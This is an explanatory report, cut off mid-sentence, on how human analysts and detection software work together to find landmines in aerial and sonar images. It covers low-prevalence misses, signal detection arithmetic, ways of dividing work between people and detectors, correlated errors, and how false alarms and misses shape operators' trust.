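In 2005 researchers at the University of Missouri-Rolla tested people on images from two US Army test sites. The images were mid-wave infrared, which records heat and, by day, some reflected sunlight. The software of the time was the RX detector, which looks for small patches that differ from their surroundings. With a single infrared band, its score for a patch is

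((average of the patch − average of the surroundings) ÷ spread of the surroundings)²

If a mine is 15 units brighter than the soil around it and the soil varies by 5 units, the score is 9. On patchy ground that varies by 15 units, the same mine scores only 1. A warm rock on smooth soil can score as high as a mine, because the formula uses only brightness. A person can also use the object's outline, its shadow and its position among other objects, so people probably help most on rocky or patchy ground.

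Earlier studies had found that RX and more sophisticated programs fell short of human analysts. In *Evaluating Operator Performance in Aided Airborne Mine Detection*, Agarwal et al. (2005) set out to find the conditions in which people improve on RX. Twenty people marked mines in images that varied by time of day, terrain and type of mine, and the study recorded their accuracy, false alarms and time per target. Saurabh Agarwal's 2007 thesis found that no single algorithm had met the performance specifications across different kinds of minefield and ground. These results concern programs that measure contrast, whereas today's neural networks learn shapes, so they are not evidence that people would outperform a network such as YOLO.

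In a second experiment, *Warfighter-in-the-loop* (Reddy and Agarwal et al., 2005) had ten people use an image-review program to judge whether a stretch of ground contained a minefield. The experiment varied whether the software's marks were available, whether participants could zoom in and how much time they had. The researchers used video recordings and interviews to classify participants as "aggressive" or "cautious", and also by how they reasoned. Some looked for individual mines, some looked for the pattern of a minefield, and some considered where a soldier would logically have put one. Those who looked mainly for individual mines raised substantially more false alarms, presumably because stray rocks seldom form a minefield-like pattern.

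Brown's (2005) thesis on both experiments, *Mental models in airborne landmine detection*, adds a fourth approach, "RX trust", which presumably means relying on the software's marks.

Rajagopal, Agarwal and Ramakrishnan (2005) report in *Simulation Based Performance Modeling for a Warfighter in the Loop Minefield Detection* that people in the laboratory detected 100 per cent of the minefields. But a person can find a minefield while missing many of its mines. The researchers also chose the images so that about half showed a minefield, which is very different from what an analyst sees in a survey.

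People also worked quickly. Ten participants took an average of about 30 seconds to review a 50 by 20 metre segment that contained mines and 19 seconds for one that did not, according to curves that Rajagopal and colleagues fitted to their times. At 19 seconds a segment, one person could review a square kilometre in less than six hours, compared with 150 hours for someone searching drone photographs for single objects. But the participants had a much easier question to answer, and a butterfly mine lying on its own would not have changed their answer.

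### The fivefold cut in false alarms

The Army required the software to find 95 per cent of minefields with fewer than 0.5 false alarms per square kilometre. A person then had to bring the false alarm rate below 0.1 while keeping detection at 95 per cent. Reddy and Agarwal et al. therefore write that the person "is expected to" cut false minefield alarms by a factor of five.

Rajagopal and colleagues assumed the fivefold cut in false alarms and did not test it. In their computer simulation, the software passed its detections to a simulated person, who wrongly accepted one false alarm in five in every run. They also set the person to detect 95 per cent of the minefields that the software passed on, so the two together found about 90 per cent. The laboratory images could hardly have tested the cut either, because they covered only 1.34 km². Software that met its requirement would raise less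 than one false alarm over that area, leaving the person almost none to reject.

The closest later comparison is a study of mine detection at sea. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego, working with the US Navy, showed six people 450 sonar images that contained 150 inert mines, according to R&D World. Route Fifty's *The cyborg approach to spotting mines at sea* (2015) reports that some of the six did better than the algorithms alone. Sonar images look very different from drone photographs, and six people are too few to give a reliable average. The proportion of mines was again far higher than in a real search.

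### When the images arrive faster than a person can look

The simulation is more informative about workload, because Rajagopal and colleagues based its viewing times on those of their participants. They assumed an aircraft flying at 70 knots that delivers a new 60-by-120-metre segment every three seconds. The software discards most segments and passes the rest to one person. Because these segments were about seven times as large as those in the laboratory, the researchers doubled and quadrupled the measured viewing times in the simulation.

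With viewing times quadrupled, and with minefields in 0.5 per cent of segments and false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the others, segments waited an average of 32 seconds to be viewed. With minefields in 5 per cent and false alarms on 2.5 per cent of the others, the average wait was two and a half hours, and about 210 segments were waiting at any time. At those rates, the software flags about 85 segments an hour, which take one person about two and a half hours to view, so roughly 400 of 680 flagged segments would still be unseen after eight hours. The researchers conclude that one person cannot keep up once minefields make up more than 1 per cent of segments and the false-alarm rate exceeds 1.5 per cent.

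The simulation did not include stress or other duties, and the simulated analyst was as accurate with 200 segments waiting as with none. A real analyst who fell behind would probably hurry and make more errors as the queue grew.

### Why people miss rare targets

For two decades, psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects search, mostly using letters, X-rays and pictures of luggage. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer, but no harder to see, raised the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent.

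Signal detection theory explains how this can happen. Suppose each photograph gives the analyst some evidence for a mine. Across empty photographs, the evidence follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across photographs with a mine, the distribution is the same except that its average is higher by *d*′, the analyst's sensitivity. The analyst marks a photograph when the evidence exceeds a threshold *t*. The miss rate is then Φ(*t* − *d*′) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

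The next table is an illustration with a *d*′ of 2.5 and 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show a mine.

| Threshold *t* | Mine photographs missed | Empty photographs marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 of 20 | 104 of 980 |
| 2.10 | 7 of 20 | 18 of 980 |
| 2.81 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 980 |

The analyst's eyesight and skill are the same in all three rows. The last row produces the fewest errors in total, and it is where an analyst ends up who simply tries to be right as often as possible. If a share *p* of the photographs shows a mine, and *m* and *c* are again the costs of a miss and of a needless check, the best threshold is

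*t* = *d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)*c* / (*pm*)] / *d*′

If a miss and a needless check are equally bad and *p* is 2 per cent, the best threshold is 2.81. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best threshold drops back to 1.25. So an analyst who has become reluctant to mark things is responding sensibly to how rare mines are, but giving too little weight to the harm a missed mine does.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift grew as the gap in prevalence widened. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. In most of the experiments, targets appeared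 in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, and very few experiments went below 1 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent of photographs in the illustrative survey.

Training seems to help little, as Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and up to 95 per cent for airport baggage screeners. Because people hide weapons in bags, the screeners' figure reflects concealment as well as rarity, as a figure for camouflaged mines would. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (2026), Schulze, Gallant and colleagues had 35 people classify simulated ships from lists of features. Participants' mistakes also tended towards the less threatening category.

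There are few remedies for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn. According to *Individual differences*, one research group tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback after each trial, and it also raised false alarms. A demining organisation could do the same with photographs from a seeded test field, and in humanitarian work the extra false alarms would usually be worth it.

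Feedback can also increase the shift toward answering "nothing there". When nearly every trial is empty, people who get feedback after each one are told repeatedly that "nothing there" was correct. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift in experiments with such feedback than in those without. A survey analyst gets almost no feedback, since deminers may check a mark weeks later and hardly anyone reports a missed mine back to the person who searched the photograph. The analyst's shift may therefore be smaller than the laboratory figures suggest. In some tasks where people sort objects one at a time without feedback, rarity has had the opposite effect, and people began to count doubtful objects as targets. An analyst who did this would mark more and more stones as mines, although Caruso and colleagues note that the reversal does not reliably appear in visual search.

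### Wandering attention

An analyst who is reluctant to report mines may look at one and decide that it is a stone. Analysts can also miss a mine by stopping the search too early or by not concentrating. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) concludes that people miss rare targets in moving displays because of how much evidence they demand, not because of how soon they give up. If the same is true of drone video, telling analysts to look longer would do little good. In eye-tracking studies of still displays, however, people often never looked directly at the rare target, and when they did, they were more likely to dismiss it.

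Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms. On displays that held a target, the group with rare targets reported more wandering, and wandering harmed their accuracy more.

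Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models and found that those with mind wandering but without rarity often predicted accuracy about as well as any other. They still conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, partly because so many earlier studies suggest one.

The result from Dewis and colleagues fits poorly with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. Wandering attention raises both misses and false alarms, which would lower measured sensitivity, but the meta-analysis found unchanged sensitivity and a higher threshold. Feedback may explain the difference. Dewis and colleagues gave participants none, to keep them from connecting their errors with wandering attention. Without feedback the threshold shifts less, so wandering attention could account for more of the effect. Survey analysts also work without immediate feedback, so the Dewis experiment may be closer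 to their situation, although finding a T among 15 Ls is much simpler than finding a mine in grass.

An analyst whose threshold for reporting a mine is too high needs reminders of what mines look like and of the consequences of missing one, while an analyst whose mind wanders needs shorter sessions, breaks or a change of task. Fatigue probably causes misses mainly by reducing attention, but Dewis and colleagues measured mind wandering within one experiment, not tiredness over a working week. Their participants were also shown a target about once every ten displays, while the analyst in the illustrative survey goes more than a week between mines.

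### Noisy images

Image noise is random variation between pixels, and it gets worse in dim light. It lowers *d*′, so analysts have less evidence whatever threshold they use. Suppose a mine differs in brightness from the soil by half the standard deviation of the noise and covers 25 pixels. Averaging over those pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √25 = 5, so *d*′ is at best 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, as in the table. If the drone flies twice as high, the mine covers about 6 pixels and the best possible *d*′ halves to 1.25.

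With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the added noise raises the miss rate from 11 to 27 per cent. When 2 per cent of photographs show a mine and the threshold is set to give the fewest errors, the same noise raises the miss rate from 62 to 99 per cent. Rarity and noise together therefore cause more misses than either does alone, because an analyst with weaker evidence in each photograph relies more on the expectation that there is nothing to find.

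Real analysts do worse than this calculation predicts, because nobody averages pixels perfectly by eye. Averaging also doesn't remove stones, leaves and shadows, which are as large as mines. More pixels only show them more clearly, which helps if the analyst can tell a stone from a mine by its shape. Flying lower helps with them and with noise, whereas looking at several photographs of the same spot helps mainly against noise, which changes from one exposure to the next.

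## What is gained when a person checks the software

A person and a detector that search the same photographs each miss some mines. If they miss different ones, together they can find more than either would alone. The gain depends on which photographs each one searches, who decides when they disagree, and how often a poor photograph causes both to miss the same mines.

### Four ways to divide the work

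This example uses invented numbers to compare four arrangements. Photographs of a survey area show 100 mines, half on sand and half in grass. The detector finds 48 on the sand and 22 in the grass, 70 in all. A person searching the photographs finds 80 per cent on either kind of ground, and is equally likely to find a mine whether or not the detector found it.

| Arrangement | What the person looks at | Mines found |
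|---|---|---|
| The software screens and the person confirms | The software's marks | 63 |
| Both search everything, and either can report a mine | All photographs | 94 |
| The person takes the doubtful cases | Places with a middling score | 82 |
| The terrain decides | The grass, while the software takes the sand | 88 |

Norwegian People's Aid's operators do screening reviews, which take the least time and remove most false alarms. However careful the operators are, screening cannot recover the 30 mines the software did not mark. It also adds the person's errors to the software's. Assuming, as in the table, that the person mistakes one real mine in ten for clutter, the person and the detector together find 63 mines, compared with 70 for the detector alone. A lower threshold would show the person more of the 30 unmarked mines, along with many more false alarms.

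If the person and the software both search every photograph, each can find mines the other misses, and only the 6 mines that both miss go undetected. But the screening arrangement was meant to spare the person this full search. The team also needs a rule for disagreements. If it reports only the objects that both marked, it finds 56 mines, fewer than either finds alone. If it reports everything that either marked, the list includes the false alarms of both, and someone has to sort them.

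When the person reviews only the doubtful cases, the result depends on whether the software's scores show where it is likely to be wrong. The table assumes that the detector gives a middling score to half of the mines it fails to mark, and that the person finds 12 of those 15. The software scores the other 15 as ordinary ground, so nobody reviews them. More mines may be missed this way on unfamiliar ground, because a detector tends to give low scores to mines that differ from its training examples.

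Dividing the work by terrain gives each kind of ground to whichever reader, the person or the software, does better there. This division finds 88 mines with half the person's effort, but neither reader checks the other's work, so missed mines are not caught later. The team also needs to have measured both readers on each kind of ground beforehand.

### The minefield-traversal model

Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University built a simulation that compares such arrangements on one task. The simulation came out of a student competition sponsored by a US Army weapons-research centre. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (Beling, 2024) describes the task as clearing a safe passage through a minefield with drones, ground vehicles and an AI detector whose accuracy varies with the conditions. A human expert can also review the images,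 which is slower but in some cases more accurate. According to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Meno and Saliba, 2025), the organisers supplied the detection components as they were, so that teams had to build a trustworthy system out of less trustworthy parts.

In Singh and Szajnfarber's simulation, a drone scans the road ahead, and the AI or the person classifies it as clear or mined. An unmanned ground vehicle then takes that road or another one. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* (2026), likens this to the Canadian Traveler Problem, a routing puzzle in which some roads may turn out to be blocked. In the simulation, though, the drone gives an uncertain warning in advance, and the vehicle can spend time removing a mine it encounters.

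The early version of the simulation in Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* used a small map. The AI took 1 minute to judge a road, and the expert took 30. Driving a road took 20 minutes, plus another 40 if it had a mine. The AI alone met no mines in 80 per cent of runs and crossed in 67 minutes. It hit one mine in 18.4 per cent of runs and two in 1.6 per cent. In a third arrangement, a person spent 5 minutes deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, and passed the road to the expert if the AI's confidence was 50 per cent or lower.

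| | AI alone | Person approves or reassigns | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 75.6 min | 101.8 min | 212 min |
| Average mines hit | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these figures are doubtful. The shares of runs work out to 0.22 mines for the AI alone, and that number also reproduces the average time (67 + 0.216 × 40 = 75.6). Another slide lists 137 minutes for the expert alone, so checking the AI saved between 35 and 110 minutes compared with using the expert throughout.

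The approver's perfect record of avoiding mines also depends on the favourable assumption that the AI is never confidently wrong about a road the vehicle then takes, because the approver reassigns only low-confidence roads. Detector performance on new ground does not support this assumption.

The full study appears in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). The study assumes that the AI and the person are right about the following shares of roads.

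| Terrain | Person | AI | Person's lead, from the middle of each range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 70–85% | 55–75% | 12.5 points |
| Grassy | 75–85% | 65–75% | 10 points |
| Wooded | 65–75% | 55–75% | 5 points |
| Swampy | 65–70% | 60–70% | 2.5 points |
| Sandy | 70–80% | 80–85% | −7.5 points |

The simulated person is more accurate than the AI everywhere except on sand. The study tested 21 combinations of seven ways to classify a road and three ways to choose a detour, and ran each setting 5,000 times. In the main series, a quarter of the roads held a mine, and maps ranged from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 junctions. With every decision, the simulated person became slightly less accurate and more willing to rely on the AI.

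| Name in the study | Who classifies the road | Mines hit as maps grew |
|---|---|---|
| Human Only | The person | Clearly worse |
| AI Only | The AI | Steady |
| Human-AI Team | The person on grass and rock, the AI elsewhere | Fairly robust |
| Human Approver | The AI, but the person redoes any road where its confidence seems too low | Clearly worse |
| Human-along-the-loop | The AI, which hands over roads it is unsure of | Much less affected than Human Only |
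| AI-along-the-loop | The person, who hands over roads they are unsure of | Much less affected than Human Only |
| AI-on-the-loop | Both, and the AI wins a disagreement if its confidence is at least 5 points higher | Much less affected than Human Only |

The human-led arrangements do poorly on large maps largely because of the assumed rate of fatigue. Each decision lowers the bottom of the person's accuracy range by 0.3 per cent and the top by 0.2 per cent, up to a limit. If these are percentage points, the person's advantage is gone after about 10 decisions in swamp, 20 in woods, 40 on grass and 50 on rock. A slower decline would keep the person ahead for longer. According to the article, good design can help people stay vigilant, and the simulation is meant to show only that fatigue can change the result even when the equipment stays the same.

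When the researchers made the whole map one terrain, the ranking of the arrangements changed. Results varied least from one terrain to another for Human Only and AI-along-the-loop, in which the person classifies first, and most for Human Approver and Human-along-the-loop, in which the AI classifies first. The team that divides roads by terrain had nothing to divide, so one reader did all the work. Every arrangement's average number of mines hit still differed by at least 1.0 between its best and worst terrain, and by as much as 1.8.

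The arrangements differed most in their response to sand, probably because it is the only terrain on which the AI classifies better than people do. Of the 210 possible pairs of arrangements, 146 differed in how their mine count changed after a switch from mixed ground to sand, compared with 38 for a switch to woods and 26 for swamp. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, also found that the arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. A team therefore cannot pick one arrangement as the best for every terrain.

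A more basic limitation for land release is that, in the model, hitting a mine only delays the vehicle by 60 minutes. The software's routing rule adds those 60 minutes, multiplied by the probability of a mine, to the driving time, so it chooses a 20-minute road with a 10 per cent risk (26 minutes on average) over a safe diagonal road of 28 minutes. That may be acceptable for an unmanned vehicle, but not for a farmer. The single accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed mines from false alarms. With mines on a quarter of the roads, a program that called every road clear would be right 75 per cent of the time, which is higher than the middle of the AI's range on every terrain but sand.

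No people took part in the runs, so the study can suggest which arrangements to test with real operators but cannot show how those operators would perform. It also assumes that both readers report perfectly calibrated confidence, which favors every arrangement that uses confidence to decide which reader judges a road.

### When both readers miss the same mine

Two readers who each miss 20 per cent of mines miss 4 per cent together if their misses are independent, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the same blur defeats both, they miss 20 per cent together and the second reader adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is

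0.04 + 0.16ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 12 per cent, so the second reader recovers two fifths of the first reader's misses instead of four fifths.

Leaves, mud, dim light and soil-coloured casings hide mines from both people and software. Software also learns to miss the kinds of mine that people overlooked when labelling its training data.

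Other errors are specific to one reader, either the person or the detector. People lose attention after a thousand empty photographs and become reluctant to mark rare objects, while detectors do not. People are less likely than detectors to make mistakes when the country or camera angle changes. A second reader therefore helps most when a tired analyst is working on clear pictures or a detector is working on ground unlike its training data, and least in tall grass.

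A test field seeded with inert mines can show how often the detector and a person miss the same mines. If 100 mines are in view and each misses 20, with 12 missed by both, the person finds 8 of the mines the detector missed. If their misses were independent, the person would be expected to find 16. The count has to come from people who searched the pictures before seeing the detector's marks, because after that their search is no longer separate from the detector's.

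Where the person and the software often make the same mistakes, using a different image makes more sense than having another person check the same one. Another of the overlapping photographs may show the spot from an angle at which no leaf covers the mine. A metal detector on the ground fails for different reasons, so it may find mines that the photographs miss.

### Counting the same evidence twice

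The same problem affects the probability that a team assigns to a mark. The evidence multiplies the odds of a mine by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is with and without a mine.

Suppose the odds of a mine at some spot are 1 to 20, or just under 5 per cent. The detector marks the spot, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the operator also judges it to be a mine, with the same ratio. If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, the odds become 1/20 × 4 × 4 = 0.8, a probability of 44 per cent. If both respond to the same round shadow, the operator's judgement adds no evidence, so the odds are 1/20 × 4 = 0.2, a probability of 17 per cent.

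For a humanitarian team this mistake does little harm, since either figure is high enough to justify a check. Double counting is more dangerous when both readers find nothing. If each misses 20 per cent of mines and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty spots, a negative result from one reader has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. Starting from the same odds, two independent negative results lower the probability of a mine to 0.2 per cent, but two with the same cause leave it at 1.0 per cent. A team that checks every spot above about 1 per cent and wrongly assumes independence will therefore skip a spot that is right at its threshold.

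Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this into a general model. They use the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which add where the ratios multiply. The person has evidence ℓ_H, the AI has evidence ℓ_A, and the person decides by the sign of

*w*_H ℓ_H + *w*_A ℓ_A

The right weights depend on the overlap λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. If the person and the AI are equally capable, both weights should be 1/(1 + λ), which is 1 with no overlap and one half with complete overlap. In the case above, an overlap of one half gives weights of two thirds and a probability of 24 per cent.

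A person who uses the right weights does at least as well as either source alone, and strictly better unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the person knows. Kong and colleagues are more interested in a person who ignores the overlap. Such a person adds ℓ_H to β̂ℓ_A, where β̂ is the person's trust in the AI and 1 means no discount. The model measures each reader's capability by a number τ, and a reader working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With β̂ = 1, the pair beats both the person and the AI when τ for the AI lies between

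(2λ − 1) τ_H and τ_H (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ)

A person and an AI together do better than either alone only when the AI's accuracy falls within a certain range. Below that range, the AI adds too little new evidence to make up for double counting the evidence they share, and the person would do better alone. Above it, the AI would do better alone. The range narrows as more of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. If the person alone is right 80 per cent of the time and half of the AI's evidence overlaps, there is no lower limit, and the pair does better as long as the AI alone is right less than about 86 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent overlaps, the AI alone has to be right between about 77 and 81 per cent of the time.

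Less trust lowers both limits. It protects a person from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also loses more of what a strong AI could add. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always the best target.

The main results assume that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, which hides much of the harm of counting evidence twice. At even odds, double counting exaggerates the person's certainty but seldom changes which answer they favour. By the formulas, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time loses at most about 1.4 points from a weak AI when β̂ = 1. Because mines are rare, double counting can push a doubtful mark over a decision threshold, as the step from 17 to 44 per cent shows. Kong and colleagues extend the model to unequal odds under additional conditions.

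Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 cases from 315 online workers in an earlier experiment called ChatBench. The workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. For each question, they gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the response of one of two AI models, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 61 per cent to 82 per cent with help. Workers helped by GPT-4o, the stronger model, were right 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Workers helped by the weaker Llama-3.1-8b were right 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.7 per cent for the model alone, a difference that could be chance.

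Workers gave the AI only about 0.29 of the weight that would be rational under the model. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule would have raised the GPT-4o team's score by 2.6 points and lowered the Llama team's by 1.4. Workers did better than the rule with Llama, the weaker AI, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

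The experiment is more informative about trust than about double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. The workers therefore had little evidence to count twice, and the data could not establish how well they allowed for it. An operator and a detector looking at the same drone photograph probably share far more evidence than a physics student and a chatbot do. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 20 per cent in mathematics to nearly none in moral reasoning, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to another. A survey team using the limits above would have to measure the overlap on its own images and the detector's accuracy on its own ground.

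### What the operator's decisions can teach the software

Each time an operator confirms or removes a mark, the decision can also go back to the software as a new example. In hyperspectral search, where software looks for pixels that resemble a reference curve, a simple way to use these examples is to average the confirmed pixels into the curve. In an invented case with two bands instead of hundreds, a new mine reflects 40 units in one band and 20 in the other, and a faded one reflects 30 in each. Treated as arrows, the two differ by 18 degrees. If the reference is the new mine and the software marks only pixels within 10 degrees of it, the software misses the faded mine. After the operator confirms a faded mine, the averaged reference becomes (35, 25), which is about 9 degrees from both, so the software marks both.

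A wrong confirmation does the opposite. If the operator confirms a stone that reflects 20 and 40, the average of stone and new mine is (30, 30), 18 degrees from each. The software then marks neither, so it misses the mine it could find before. Feedback therefore needs a safeguard, such as adding only marks that deminers have checked by digging or that a second person has confirmed.

The operator can also correct only what appears on the screen. In the example, the faded mine falls outside the 10-degree limit, so the operator would not have seen it marked. Someone has to search some unmarked ground, or temporarily loosen the limit, to give the software anything new to learn from.

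Feedback from the field is also biased, because it reveals some errors more readily than others. The Purdue University team in the Army competition used a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and shifts towards those that have worked, to choose how to share control between person and AI. In a minefield, a mine that the software missed is soon discovered when a vehicle drives onto it, but a false alarm goes uncorrected when the vehicle avoids a clear road. Humanitarian deminers, by contrast, discover false alarms because they dig at the marks, while a missed mine under unmarked ground may stay unknown for years.

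A detector that learns from one operator's feedback picks up that operator's habits, so the two share more errors. The detector will score higher on marks the operator has judged, but the operator will catch fewer of its errors at the next check.

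## How errors and conditions shape operators' trust and reliance

The errors operators see can change how much they rely on a detector. After a run of false alarms, an operator may start dismissing the detector's marks at a glance, including correct ones. An operator who finds a mine that the detector missed may go back to searching every photograph by eye. Most experiments on these reactions tested students on simulated tasks, some of which bear little resemblance to searching aerial photographs for mines.

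### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

A detector advises operators both when it marks a spot and when it leaves ground unmarked. False alarms weaken the first kind of advice, and misses weaken the second. Suppose again that a detector searches 1,000 squares of ground, 50 of which hold a mine.

| Detector's errors | Marks that are real | Blank squares that hold a mine |
|---|---|---|
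| 60 false alarms, 10 misses | 40% | 1.1% |
| 120 false alarms, 10 misses | 25% | 1.2% |
| 60 false alarms, 20 misses | 33% | 2.2% |

Doubling the false alarms makes each mark much less believable but hardly changes the risk in an unmarked square. Doubling the misses doubles that risk and also makes marks a little less believable, because fewer of them are real.

False alarms and misses tend to affect people's behaviour differently. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), an article in *Human Factors*, explains that people respond less to an alarm as false alarms become more common, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. As misses become more common, people depend less on the system's silence and check for themselves. The article cites earlier experiments that tend to support both patterns. It calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and acting on silence "reliance",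 whereas Raees and Papangelis use "reliance" for both.

In humanitarian survey, operators respond to misses by searching the unmarked ground again, which is slow but safe. Their response to false alarms is more dangerous, because an operator who has stopped believing the marks may remove a real one. This can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the illustrative survey of 60,000 photographs, the middle threshold produced 34 true marks and 600 false ones, and the low threshold produced 45 true marks and 6,000 false ones. If the operator keeps 95 per cent of the true marks on the shorter list, 32 mine photographs remain after review. A tired and sceptical operator who keeps 70 per cent of those on the longer list also ends up with about 32.

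Navies use software to look for mines in sonar images. According to Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, developers typically set such software to avoid misses, and the resulting false alarms tend to lower operators' trust and reliance.

Operators also see every false alarm on the list, but they discover a miss only by searching unmarked ground or hearing about it later. As the SULAND_v2 test showed, nearly all of a detector's marks can be correct while most of the mines go unmarked. Spot checks may not help much. If the detector in the illustrative survey misses 16 of the 50 mine photographs, an operator who rechecks 1,000 unmarked photographs at random has only a 24 per cent chance of finding any of them, and a check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less necessary.

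A false alarm can cause a miss in the same picture. In an experiment with 115 professional airport security screeners, an explosives detector sometimes marked the wrong part of an X-ray image of a bag that contained a gun or a knife. The screeners missed more knives when the detector did this than when it did not. An operator who checks a marked stone may likewise miss the butterfly mine beside it. Because the screeners were professionals looking at realistic images, their errors are better evidence about trained operators than students' errors are. However, a bag is a much smaller and more crowded scene than a field.

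People may also react simply to how often the software raises an alarm. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton conclude this in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, from the first experiment in a planned series, partly run by the US Naval Research Laboratory. They suggest that the result came from the experiment's simple rewards, which included no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. If survey operators behaved the same way, they would react alike to a detector that makes many correct marks over a dense minefield and one that makes many false marks over stony ground.

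### An experiment with a human and an automated adviser

A 2023 experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada tested whether false alarms lower trust in mine-detection software. Fifty psychology students, about 20 years old on average, looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. For each image they gave a first answer, saw advice from an automated recognition system and a "co-commander", and then gave a final answer. The students believed the co-commander was another participant in the next room, but a program supplied the advice.

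The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of the automated system. Both were wrong on 30.6 per cent of images but made different kinds of error.

| Adviser | False alarms, share of all images | Misses, share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| System with many false alarms | 25% | 5.6% |
| System with many misses | 5.6% | 25% |
| Co-commander, both groups | 13.5% | 13.5% |

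The students completed questionnaires on their trust in each adviser and their confidence in themselves before the main task and after each of its three blocks. Trust in the automated system fell as the task went on, but the type of error had no detectable effect on it (p = 0.47).

The type of error affected how students saw themselves and their co-commander. Those whose system missed many mines became more confident in their own ability over the three blocks, while the other group did not. They also trusted the co-commander more, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.049). The researchers suggest that these students found mines the system had left unmarked and credited themselves and the co-commander. Students in the other group may have taken many false alarms for real mines, in which case they had no reason to think less of the system.

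This is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm to trust. With 25 students in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers also told the students that the system compared objects with a database of known mine features, which may have made its errors seem excusable. The published results cover only the questionnaires, and the researchers held back the behavioural data for a separate paper. The students may have accepted fewer marks from the system with many false alarms even though they reported the same trust in it.

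The students searched poor-quality images for mines, so their task is closer to a survey operator's work than most tasks studied in this field. But sonar images look very different from drone photographs, and at least a quarter of these images must have contained a mine, because one system missed mines in 25 per cent of them. The students also answered before they saw any advice, whereas a survey operator usually starts from the system's marks.

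Having two advisers may itself encourage people to rely on their own judgment. When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them always agrees with the operator's first answer, so the operator can keep it and still be in the majority. In a 2015 two-adviser experiment by Merritt and colleagues, trust in the automation predicted how much people depended on it only in the first half of the task. Operators on a survey team could also rely more on themselves when a colleague gives a second opinion on the detector's marks.

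### How trust changes from trial to trial

A questionnaire given only at the end of an experiment doesn't show how trust changed along the way. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who rated their trust after each of 100 trials. They steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The steering and the images were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time, so they had to neglect the steering to check an image. The drones also reported whether they had detected a threat, and the researchers set the reliability of these reports at 70, 80 or 90 per cent.

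Guo and Yang describe trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Expected trust is α/(α + β). Each correct report adds an amount *w*ₛ to α, and each wrong report adds *w*_f to β. For example, let α start at 100 and β at 50, and let *w*ₛ be 20 and *w*_f be 50. Trust then starts at 67 per cent. If the first report is correct, trust rises to 71 per cent, and if it is wrong, trust falls to 50 per cent. After that first error, five correct reports in a row would return trust to 67 per cent. After 40 correct and 10 wrong reports, trust is 62 per cent, and the next report moves it only to 63 or 60 per cent because the totals have grown.

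In the long run, trust in a system with reliability *r* settles at

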